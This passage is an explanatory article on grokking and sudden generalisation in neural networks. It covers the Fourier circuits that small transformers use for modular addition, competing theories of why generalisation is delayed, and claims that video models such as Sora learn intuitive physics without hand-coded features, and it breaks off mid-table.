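# Grokking and sudden generalisation at scale: do abilities such as intuitive physics appear without hand-coded features?

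## What the question is, and three kinds of sudden change

Grokking is a pattern in the training of some neural networks. The network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then, often abruptly, starts to get them right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) saw this pattern in small networks that learned arithmetic tables and named it in *Grokking*.

People now also use the word "grokking" to explain why much larger models seem to gain abilities all at once. One ability that often comes up is intuitive physics, the expectations about objects that infants show in their first year, such as that a ball still exists when a screen hides it and does not pass through a wall. Engineers used to write part of these expectations into machines by hand, but some recent video models seem to have acquired them without any such hand-coding. Whether the models really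 did so and whether grokking had anything to do with it are separate questions, and the evidence for each comes from quite different experiments.

### Networks, training and held-out data

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer gives the answer. The network stores what it learns in adjustable constants called parameters, or weights. The arithmetic networks of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 parameters, while large models have billions.

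Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained networks to continue videos of a simulated ball in motion. Each network received the first three frames and had to produce the other twenty-nine. A network's parameters start out random, so its output is useless at first. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. At each small training step, a program nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples. Kang and colleagues ran 100,000 steps with 256 videos in each batch.

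A low loss on the training examples may be little evidence of generalisation, because a network with enough parameters can fit examples that follow no pattern at all. Researchers therefore also measure performance on examples kept out of training, called held-out, validation or test data. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on the held-out ones. Grokking starts from overfitting, and the generalisation delay is how long the network trains in that state before it does well on the held-out data. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours solutions with small weights.

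Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from particular moments in training, to see how it changed along the way. They also repeat runs with different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing it alone can change how a run turns out. Pretraining is the long first stage of training a large model, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The model works through a huge general collection of text or video on a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting the next word or filling in a hidden patch of a frame.

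### Three changes that people call sudden

Grokking is sudden over training time. As one network trains on the same data throughout, its accuracy on held-out examples stays flat and then climbs. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training examples within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do the same on the held-out examples.

An emergent ability is one at which smaller models perform near chance and larger models perform well above it. The horizontal axis of the chart now shows model size, or the amount of data or computing used in training, and each point is a separate model at the end of its training, so the jump is between models. Researchers still dispute how much of the jump comes from the way they score the answers.

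A change can also be sharp from layer to layer inside one trained network. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) froze the parameters of several video models and fitted a probe to every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a clip showed a possible or an impossible event. On the early layers of their main models, the probe did about as well as chance. Roughly a third of the way through, its accuracy rose steeply to between 85 and 95 per cent. Joseph and colleagues call this region the "Physics Emergence Zone". The name is slightly misleading, because the rise occurs across layers rather than over time. It shows where in the trained network's calculation the information becomes easy to read.

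Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others. Suppose researchers train ten models of increasing size, and only the largest three predict that a ball rolling behind a screen will come out on the other side. Each of those three may have improved smoothly throughout training. Grokking in a small network trained on an arithmetic table does not show what a network ten times its size would do. A sharp rise in probe accuracy a third of the way through a network's layers is compatible with either gradual or sudden learning, because even a network that learned gradually may need several layers of processing before a simple probe can read out the answer.

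Grokking and emergence can be connected, though. Suppose a small model needs 200,000 training steps to find a rule and a large one needs 50,000. If researchers stop both at 100,000, only the large model succeeds, but the small one would have found the rule with more training. This is probably the most reasonable version of the idea that grokking explains emergent abilities. To establish it, researchers would have to keep training the small model and inspect the large model's checkpoints, since comparing finished models isn't enough.

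Researchers use the word "emerge" for all of these things and for others, so it does not tell them apart. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, mean mainly that nobody built the understanding in. One of their models scored above 85 per cent on a benchmark of possible and impossible events with only 115 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so this is hardly an ability that appears only at large scale.

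### What designers used to build in

A hand-coded feature is a representation or rule that designers put into a system instead of having the system learn it from data. In physical reasoning, such features often followed a theory of how people reason about physical events. *Intuitive Physics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the mind as turning what it sees into a physical description of the scene, then running that description forward step by step to predict what happens next.

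Several groups built systems on this plan. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) used a physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects in a video game by computing forces and collisions. The designers decided in advance that the world contains objects with mass, position, shape and friction, and the system inferred their values from images and video. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) used one module to divide the picture into objects, most of which it treated as ellipsoids, and a physics engine with some randomness to track them.

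Later designs handed more of the work to learning. Riochet, Sivic and colleagues (2020), in *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos*, trained a network to predict how objects move, but they supplied it with depth (the distance from the camera) and with object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. A ready-made detector produced the masks. They also wrote the formula that updates an object's position:

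p₁ = p₀ + δt·v₀ + (δt²/2)·d

Here p₀ and v₀ are the old position and velocity, δt is the time step, and d is the correction for changing velocity. The network had to learn only d, because the rest of the formula is textbook mechanics.

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) describe a DeepMind system that learned how objects move and interact without a hand-coded formula. The system was still given the objects, through perfect masks from the dataset that marked where each one was and matched it from one frame to the next. Comparison models without object-by-object descriptions did no better than chance, even with more computational capacity. At the time, this seemed a good reason to think that a learner needs to start with objects.

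A system without hand-coded features has none of this built in. It receives video and has to form for itself whatever it uses in place of objects, depth or velocity. V-JEPA, the model Garrido and colleagues studied, learns by predicting the hidden parts of a video. It predicts an abstract description of those parts, and it learns how to form that description at the same time.

People still choose the architecture (how the layers connect), the training objective (what the loss measures) and the data for such a system. These choices matter a great deal. When Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA only on short clips of simple motions, such as someone throwing something, it scored almost at chance, but it did well when trained on tutorial videos on subjects like cooking. Choosing tutorials affects how much physics the model learns, but it does not put any physics into the design.

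One way to find the line is to imagine training videos from a world with other laws, in which things fall upwards and vanish behind screens. A model trained to fill in hidden patches would work just as well there, but it would learn different regularities. A physics engine would give wrong answers, and a tracker that reserves a lasting place in memory for each object would wrongly assume that objects persist. The line is not perfectly sharp, because a network that cuts video into small blocks of neighbouring pixels and frames also starts with an assumption about space and time, though a far weaker one than that solid objects exist and persist.

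### The claim for Sora

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on its video generator Sora, contains the best-known claim that physical abilities can appear without hand-coding. Sora was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise and then generates a video from noise alone. OpenAI compressed videos, cut them into blocks spanning a small area and a short time, and trained the network to recover the clean blocks from noisy ones. Every video had text captions, so the model learned from text as well as pixels.

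According to OpenAI, people and scenery in Sora's videos moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turned. People, animals and objects often, "though not always", persisted while hidden or out of frame. OpenAI wrote that these properties appeared "without any explicit inductive biases for 3D, objects, etc." and called them "purely phenomena of scale". An inductive bias is a preference built into a model's design before it is trained on any data.

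The two phrases make separate claims, and OpenAI gave better evidence for one than for the other. The design it described has no masks or physics engine, which fits the statement about biases, although the company withheld the details of the model. Testing the statement about scale would require scoring an ability such as object permanence in smaller and larger training efforts. OpenAI published no such scores. It showed that the general quality of samples improved over the course of training, and it judged physical abilities by looking at examples. It did not claim that any change was abrupt or mention grokking, so describing Sora as a case of grokking is the reader's own interpretation. OpenAI also reported that glass did not shatter properly, eating did not always change the food, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

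In September 2025, OpenAI repeated in *Sora 2 is here* that object permanence had "emerged from scaling up pre-training compute", and conceded that in earlier video models a missed basketball might teleport to the hoop. The Sora product has been unavailable since April 2026. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, is more sceptical, arguing that current video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour (things mostly fall, liquids flow) but do not enforce physical laws.

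### Testing what a model has learned about a thrown ball

Suppose a model trains on videos of balls thrown horizontally at 5 to 10 metres per second. Without air resistance, every ball drops about 1.2 metres in the first half second, and the horizontal distance it travels is its speed multiplied by half a second. Kang and colleagues write such laws in a general form. If z is the state of the scene, here the ball's position and velocity, then the state a short time δ later is approximately z + δF(z), where F is the law. For the thrown ball, F keeps the horizontal velocity constant and increases the downward velocity at a constant rate.

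Memorisation is storing information about particular training examples that does not help with new ones, such as the exact path of the ball in video 4,071. Learned structure is an internal rule or representation that gives correct answers on cases the model has not stored. It need not look like the equation, as long as something in the network plays the role of F. One network can contain both. Case-based generalisation falls between the two, because the model answers a new case by imitating the most similar training example.

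Kang and colleagues argue that predictions about unseen situations separate a learned law from memorised data, and they distinguish test cases by their relation to the training data. An in-distribution case comes from the same range as the training data but is not in it, such as a new throw at 7.3 metres per second. Success on such a case rules out simple recall, but the model may still be imitating similar examples. A model that averages its stored throws at 7.2 and 7.4 metres per second will correctly place the ball 3.65 metres away after half a second without having learned any general law.

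An out-of-distribution case lies outside the range of speeds in the training data. At 15 metres per second, for example, the ball should be 7.5 metres away, but a model that copies its fastest stored throw puts it at 5. A model that fails this test may have only memorised throws, or it may have learned a rule that holds only within the training range and so is not the law of motion.

Combinatorial generalisation means handling new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. Suppose large balls appeared only in slow throws and small balls only in fast ones, and the test is a large ball thrown fast. The correct path does not depend on size, so a model that imitates training examples gets it right if it copies a fast small ball and wrong if it copies a slow large one. The result therefore also suggests which similarities the model relies on.

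These distinctions are only as reliable as the experimenter's knowledge of the training data. With a commercial video generator, nobody outside the company can say whether a test scene, or something very like it, was in the training set. *Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) tested video generators on 1,487 recordings of stumbles, kitchen errors and other mishaps. It calls these recordings out-of-distribution only because they depart from everyday routine, and does not claim that such scenes were absent from the training data. An arithmetic table avoids this problem because the experimenter knows every entry and decides which ones to leave out.

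## A small network that learns modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on remainders. The sum of two numbers modulo 12 is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Here 12 is the modulus, and other whole numbers can take its place. Modulo 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves 2. When the modulus is prime, division by any number except zero also works. Dividing 3 by 5 modulo 7 means finding the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. That number is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves 3 when divided by 7.

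All the sums modulo 7 fit in a table of 49 cells. Power and colleagues trained networks on part of such a table and tested them on the missing cells. In their best-known run, they trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a little over 4,600 cells. Transformers, the design behind most language models, read a sequence of symbols and use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one position to another. The network read each cell as a short equation and had to supply the last symbol.

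The network received each of the 97 numbers as an unrelated token instead of as digits, so nothing in the input showed that 41 is one more than 40. It could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations in its half of the table. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku.

The network soon fitted its training cells but barely generalised until about step 100,000. Its loss on the held-out cells rose for most of that time. Power and colleagues had chosen settings that made the delay easy to see, with no weight decay in this run. In other experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed. On some tables, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training cells, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

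### Adding by turning round a circle

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay roughly on a ring. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network uses the ring to add.

The network was a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network saw 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, during training. Each training step used all of the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent, while accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 per cent after around 10,000 epochs.

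The trained network places each number a on a circle at an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/p. The modulus is p, a full turn in radians is 2π, and k is a whole number called the frequency. Counting from 0 up to p goes round the circle k times, so neighbouring numbers lie further apart when k = 14 than when k = 1. The network stores each position as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

It then combines the coordinates of a and b. Two textbook identities give the position reached by turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b:

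cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The network needs no separate step for the remainder, because turning past a full circle leads back to the same positions. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the right answer. The network computes this cosine at several frequencies, adds the results and picks the c with the highest total.

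Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. With k = 1, each number is worth a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and the 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
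| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 more than the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3. Adding the second frequency increases the gap to 1.60, because 1 and 3 are further from 2 on the second circle than on the first. Adding k = 3 as well would give the right answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

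The size of the right answer's lead matters because the network computes its cosines only approximately, so a small error could put a wrong answer ahead if the scores were close. With 113 candidates, some scores are very close at any single frequency. Combining frequencies widens the gap, because only the right answer scores high at all of them. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.96) but well below zero at frequency 52.

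*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, the number it needs to score the correct answer well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper also reports networks that solve the task with a single frequency, but these are rare and score the correct answer only slightly above the others.

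### Taking frequencies away

Nanda and colleagues first looked for this algorithm in the network's weights and activity. The layer that encodes the numbers made substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. The network outputs about 1.4 million scores in total, one for every combination of a, b and c. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95 per cent of their variation.

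A formula can closely fit a network's output without describing how the network produces it, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The loss was already tiny, so the improvement has no practical value, but it shows that the other components were not helping the network's performance. When they blocked the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

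Four more networks, trained with different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. The training method also affects how many frequencies a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports tests on addition modulo 31, in which networks trained in the usual way needed, on average, 6.7 of their strongest frequencies to recover 95 per cent of their full accuracy. Networks trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3. Because removing any part of a network might damage it, the tests also compared removing the strongest frequencies with removing the same number at random. Removing the strongest always reduced accuracy more.

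### What changed before accuracy jumped

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they could look for it in checkpoints from earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while accuracy still looks flat.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed and everything else stays. Removing them barely raises the loss if the network has memorised its pairs, because memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies, but raises it sharply if the network relies on the circuit.

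In the main run, these measures divided training into three phases. The first, memorisation, lasted until about epoch 1,400. During this phase the network fitted its training pairs without using the circuit, so the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high.

Circuit formation lasted until about epoch 9,400. During this phase the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network gradually came to rely on the circuit even for pairs it had already memorised. The weights also shrank. The ordinary training and test losses were nearly flat and gave little sign that the network was still learning.

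Cleanup lasted until about epoch 14,000. Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, the weights shrank faster, and the test loss dropped suddenly because the remnants of memorisation no longer added noise to the scores for new pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed this noise themselves at checkpoints before the drop, by keeping only the five frequencies, the network did better on new pairs.

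The structure therefore grew smoothly, and most of it was in place before accuracy jumped. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, saw the same order of events in a larger set of runs. They trained 30 similar transformers on addition modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. All 29 had fitted their training pairs by step 250, but they reached 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs between step 6,500 and step 21,000. On average, the restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before that point, and the excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before it. Accuracy was also rising by then. It climbed fairly quickly rather than all at once, from an average of 16 per cent 3,000 steps before the 95 per cent mark to 82 per cent 500 steps before it.

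These measures are limited as a warning sign because researchers can compute them only after finding the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, notes that progress measures generally come from a completed mechanism and are then applied to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. A general measure of wave patterns in the weights is not a reliable warning either. Mehendale and Chopra found that it rose before most of the jumps, but also in all seven of their runs that memorised and never generalised.

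Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found early structure with a test that does not require knowing the algorithm. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31, using an unusual training rule that keeps changing the weights even when the loss is flat. At each stage, they fitted a new output layer, kept separate from the network, to the hidden layer's activity, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on the held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. In that setting at least, the hidden layer held the information needed for new pairs well before the network used it properly.

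### Disagreement about the middle step

Later researchers mostly agree that these networks place numbers on circles and add up scores from several frequencies, but they disagree about how the networks combine a and b. The trigonometric identities require multiplying cosines and sines, and Nanda and colleagues traced part of this multiplication to attention.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network does if its attention is fixed and cannot multiply in this way. They found that it takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b. The midpoint generally lies inside the circle, and the line through it and the centre depends only on a + b, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle where the midpoint falls. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza and the original one the Clock. The Pizza's score has an extra factor:

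|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor shrinks when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for the pair 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 1. With k = 2, the factor for 5 and 1 rises to 0.90. Extra frequencies therefore help with pairs that a single frequency handles poorly, as well as widening the lead. In one Pizza network for addition modulo 59, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three circles gave 91.4 per cent.

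The Pizza formula also fitted that network's scores better, explaining about 99 per cent of the variation for each circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues found that fairly small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one method to the other, and that some networks ran several imperfect versions at once.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two kinds of network differ. They compared 703 trained networks and found nearly the same arrangement in both kinds. The inputs to the neurons formed a flat disc, as expected if the network adds the two positions together. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock had this disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock's middle step, in which the sum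 sits on the circle straight after attention, "does not occur naturally in practice". Their comparison covers only one modulus, 59, but it still gives good reason to doubt that attention does the multiplication in the way the first account described. The results fit the rest of that account well, since the final scores in these networks still lie roughly on a circle.

McCracken and colleagues had already proposed a description general enough to cover both methods. It borrows from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a whole number below 91 can be recovered from its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors that would give exact groups, but each frequency can still favour a loose group of candidates,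 and these groups overlap most strongly at the right answer. This description is more abstract than the Clock or the Pizza, so it can't be used to decide between them.

Other researchers have asked why training arrives at these waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide network with suitable cosine weights will almost certainly add correctly, but this shows only that such a solution exists. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial explanation of how training finds one, for simpler networks without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strong and well aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows faster than the others until it dominates. The random start would also explain why networks with different seeds end up with different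 frequencies. Individual neurons give noisy, biased signals, but across many neurons the errors largely cancel, as in a majority vote.

Some details of the original network also remain open. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examined how neurons in the circuit that Nanda and colleagues identified stretch and bend the circles at each of the five frequencies, and found that the algorithm does not fully determine this geometry.

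### What a complete table makes possible

Whichever side of these disputes is right, the networks do more than memorise. Nanda and colleagues tested their network on all of the nearly 9,000 pairs left out of its training, which it could not answer from memory. Copying the answer from a neighbouring cell would not work either, because moving one cell along a row or column always changes the answer. Other cells do share the same answer (6 + 3 and 5 + 4, for example), but the network cannot identify them until it has learned something about addition.

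High accuracy on new pairs would by itself be strong evidence that the network had learned a rule. Researchers can also write the rule down, find it in the weights, break the network by removing it, and follow its growth through training. Together, these checks give the strongest proof available of learned structure, stronger than any test based only on a model's answers.

This standard is hard to meet elsewhere because the task is so unusual. Addition modulo 113 follows one exact rule, and its inputs are limited to the whole numbers from 0 to 112, so every test is a new combination of familiar symbols. Success is a clear case of combinatorial generalisation, but it doesn't show what a network does outside the range of its training data, such as when a ball is thrown faster than any it has seen. The network also went through the same few thousand examples around 10,000 times before it generalised,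 far more repetition than most large models get in pretraining. Even in this simple setting, taking one small circuit apart required a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks.

In their experiments, the gap between training and test loss disappeared when the network trained on a large enough share of the table, and both losses fell sharply together some way into training. Networks trained on different shares of the table still learned broadly the same algorithm. A network can therefore learn this algorithm without grokking, and the absence of delayed generalisation is no evidence that a model has merely memorised.

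## Why the rule arrives late

Once a network has fitted every training example, its training loss is close to zero, so further training has little error left to correct. An explanation of the delay must identify a slow process that still moves the network from memorised answers to the rule. Most proposed explanations involve the weight norm, which measures the overall size of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

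### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, note that the training loss can keep falling after the model gets every training answer right, because it falls whenever the right answer's score rises further above the others. Larger weights produce larger scores, so reducing the loss pushes the weights up while weight decay shrinks them. This balance favours circuits that produce high scores from a small weight norm, a property that Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

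On this account, a network groks if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first. As the general circuit develops, training strengthens it and weakens the memorising one because this lowers the total loss, and accuracy on new examples rises. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation with a toy model made of two fixed lookup tables whose strengths could change during training, and it reproduced the delay. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when they made both tables equally quick to learn, the delay vanished.

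A memorising circuit has to store something extra for almost every new training example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly already handles it. With enough data, the general circuit should therefore need a smaller weight norm to reach a given score. With very few examples, memorising may need the smaller norm, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equal. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much of the addition table that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric method. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given score, but the adding networks did not.

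The theory also predicted a reversal, which Varma and colleagues named ungrokking. They trained a network on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training it on a small part of the same table, which contained no new or contradictory examples. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table collapsed from 100 per cent to nearly zero. The collapse began at about the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. Close to this critical size, the two circuits can also end up about equally strong. In at least six of 200 runs near that size, accuracy settled at a middling level, 83 per cent in one example.

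Few theories of grokking have predicted such an odd result in advance, so the evidence for circuit efficiency is unusually good. But the theory depends on weight decay, and the best-known run by Power and colleagues grokked without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, mildly favours efficient circuits even without weight decay. They also do not explain why the general circuit develops slowly, which is half of the problem.

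Modular arithmetic gives a sharp jump because its circuits fall into two groups with nothing in between. The same mechanism may not produce a jump in a larger language model, which needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. These circuits probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they form.

### Large starting weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to the size of a network's initial weights. They measured the lowest training loss a network could reach at each fixed weight norm, and that network's test loss. Training loss was always low above a certain norm, but test loss was low only within a limited range of norms. A network that starts with very large weights therefore soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, but it generalises only if something shrinks its weights into that range.

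If weight decay does all the shrinking, the norm falls exponentially, and the time needed is

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

where w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm at which the network generalises and γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving γ doubles the wait. Doubling the starting norm only adds a fixed amount to it, because of the logarithm.

This suggested a way to cause grokking on purpose. Liu and colleagues took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the network's starting weights. The network fitted the training images quickly but improved on new ones much later. The effect was weaker with film reviews. With starting weights six times the normal size, the network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise only around step 1,000. To prevent grokking, they reduced the starting weights of a transformer learning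 modular addition and rescaled its weights after every step to hold their norm constant. Accuracy on training and test pairs then rose almost together.

Ordinary image classifiers rarely grok, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how much a task depends on a good internal representation. Raw pixels are already a fairly good basis for telling digits apart, but the unrelated tokens of an arithmetic table are useless until the network has arranged them.

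One of their own experiments does not fit the formula. A network that predicted a property of molecules showed a delayed drop in test loss with weight decay set to zero, even though the formula gives an infinite delay in that case.

### Lazy training and feature learning

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct counterexample. A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay grokked even though its weight norm rose during training. A theory in which generalisation is delayed until the weights shrink cannot explain that run.

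Their own explanation concerns features, meaning what the neurons inside a network respond to. A network can fit its data by moving every weight so slightly that its features stay as the random start left them. Researchers call this lazy training. The output then follows a simple approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here x is the input, w₀ the starting weights and w the current ones, and ∇f(w₀, x) measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. Because this gradient is fixed at the start, the network only learns to mix random features. In the feature-learning regime, also called rich training, the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change.

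Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, using features that work badly on new cases, and then slowly learns better ones. One setting, a number α that multiplies the network's output, controls how lazy the training is. If α is 1,000, the output before multiplication needs to change by only 0.001 to raise the final output by 1, so tiny changes to the weights are enough.

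Most of their analysis uses a task simple enough for exact mathematics. The target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs, so it has no linear part. Early in training, the network nevertheless moved toward a linear function because its random features made one easy to fit, and the test loss rose. Later, its weights lined up with the target and the test loss fell. Lazy training needs on the order of D² examples to learn such a target, while feature learning needs closer to D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. When the number of examples falls between the two, the network can generalise only by changing its features, which makes a delay possible.

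Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. The same adjustment made grokking fade in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, and in the MNIST network of Liu and colleagues without changing its starting weights. Large starting weights therefore seem to matter mainly because they are one of several ways to make a network lazy.

How well the random features suit the task also affects when, or whether, the network generalises. Kumar and colleagues built answers from patterns that the starting network could fit with varying ease. With the easiest pattern, training and test performance improved together. With the 70th easiest, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.

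This account covers more cases than the others, but it does not predict how long the delay will be or how many examples a task requires. Kumar and colleagues say that the adaptive optimisers used in most grokking experiments, which give each weight its own step size, remain poorly understood. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supplies some of the missing theory by deriving a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, then a much slower drift among solutions that fit the training data equally well. It notes that, without weight decay, the change tends to come later and be less sharp.

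Weight decay therefore seems to be something that can speed up grokking but is not necessary for it. In Mehendale and Chopra's experiments, a simple network without attention learned addition modulo 97 and reached 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay, and after about 13,400 with weight decay at 0.1. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which regularisation (weight decay and similar pressures) changes the delay or blocks generalisation but is not needed to produce it. The role of the weight norm is less settled. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight norm and grokking as widely observed but the causal link as unclear.

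### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, return to the case with weight decay and try to calculate the wait. Their law is:

T_grok − T_mem = Θ( (1/γ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²) )

T_mem is the step at which the network has memorised its training data, and T_grok is the step at which it generalises. The squared norms are those of the memorising network and the network after grokking. The rate γ is the learning rate (the size of each training step) multiplied by the weight decay, or somewhat more for AdamW, the adaptive optimiser Truong and colleagues used. Θ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor. The formula of Liu and colleagues uses the same idea, but Truong and colleagues derive both an upper and a lower limit for the delay.

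Their runs on addition modulo 97 used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so each step shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent and the squared norm by about 0.2 per cent. The squared norm averaged 4,297 at memorisation and 307 after grokking, a 14-fold fall. At 0.2 per cent per step, that fall would take about 1,320 steps (ln 14 ÷ 0.002). The measured delay averaged 950 steps, probably because accuracy passed 99 per cent before the norm had finished falling.

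The derivation assumes that weight decay is used, that the optimiser can memorise the data despite it, and that the memorising solution has the larger norm. It also treats the network as linear in its weights while the norm shrinks. According to Kumar and colleagues, this lazy approximation breaks down during grokking. The experiments used a much narrower network than the proof requires, but Truong and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that the norm fell along a nearly perfect exponential curve.

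They tested the law in 293 training runs. These are the results for different strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|
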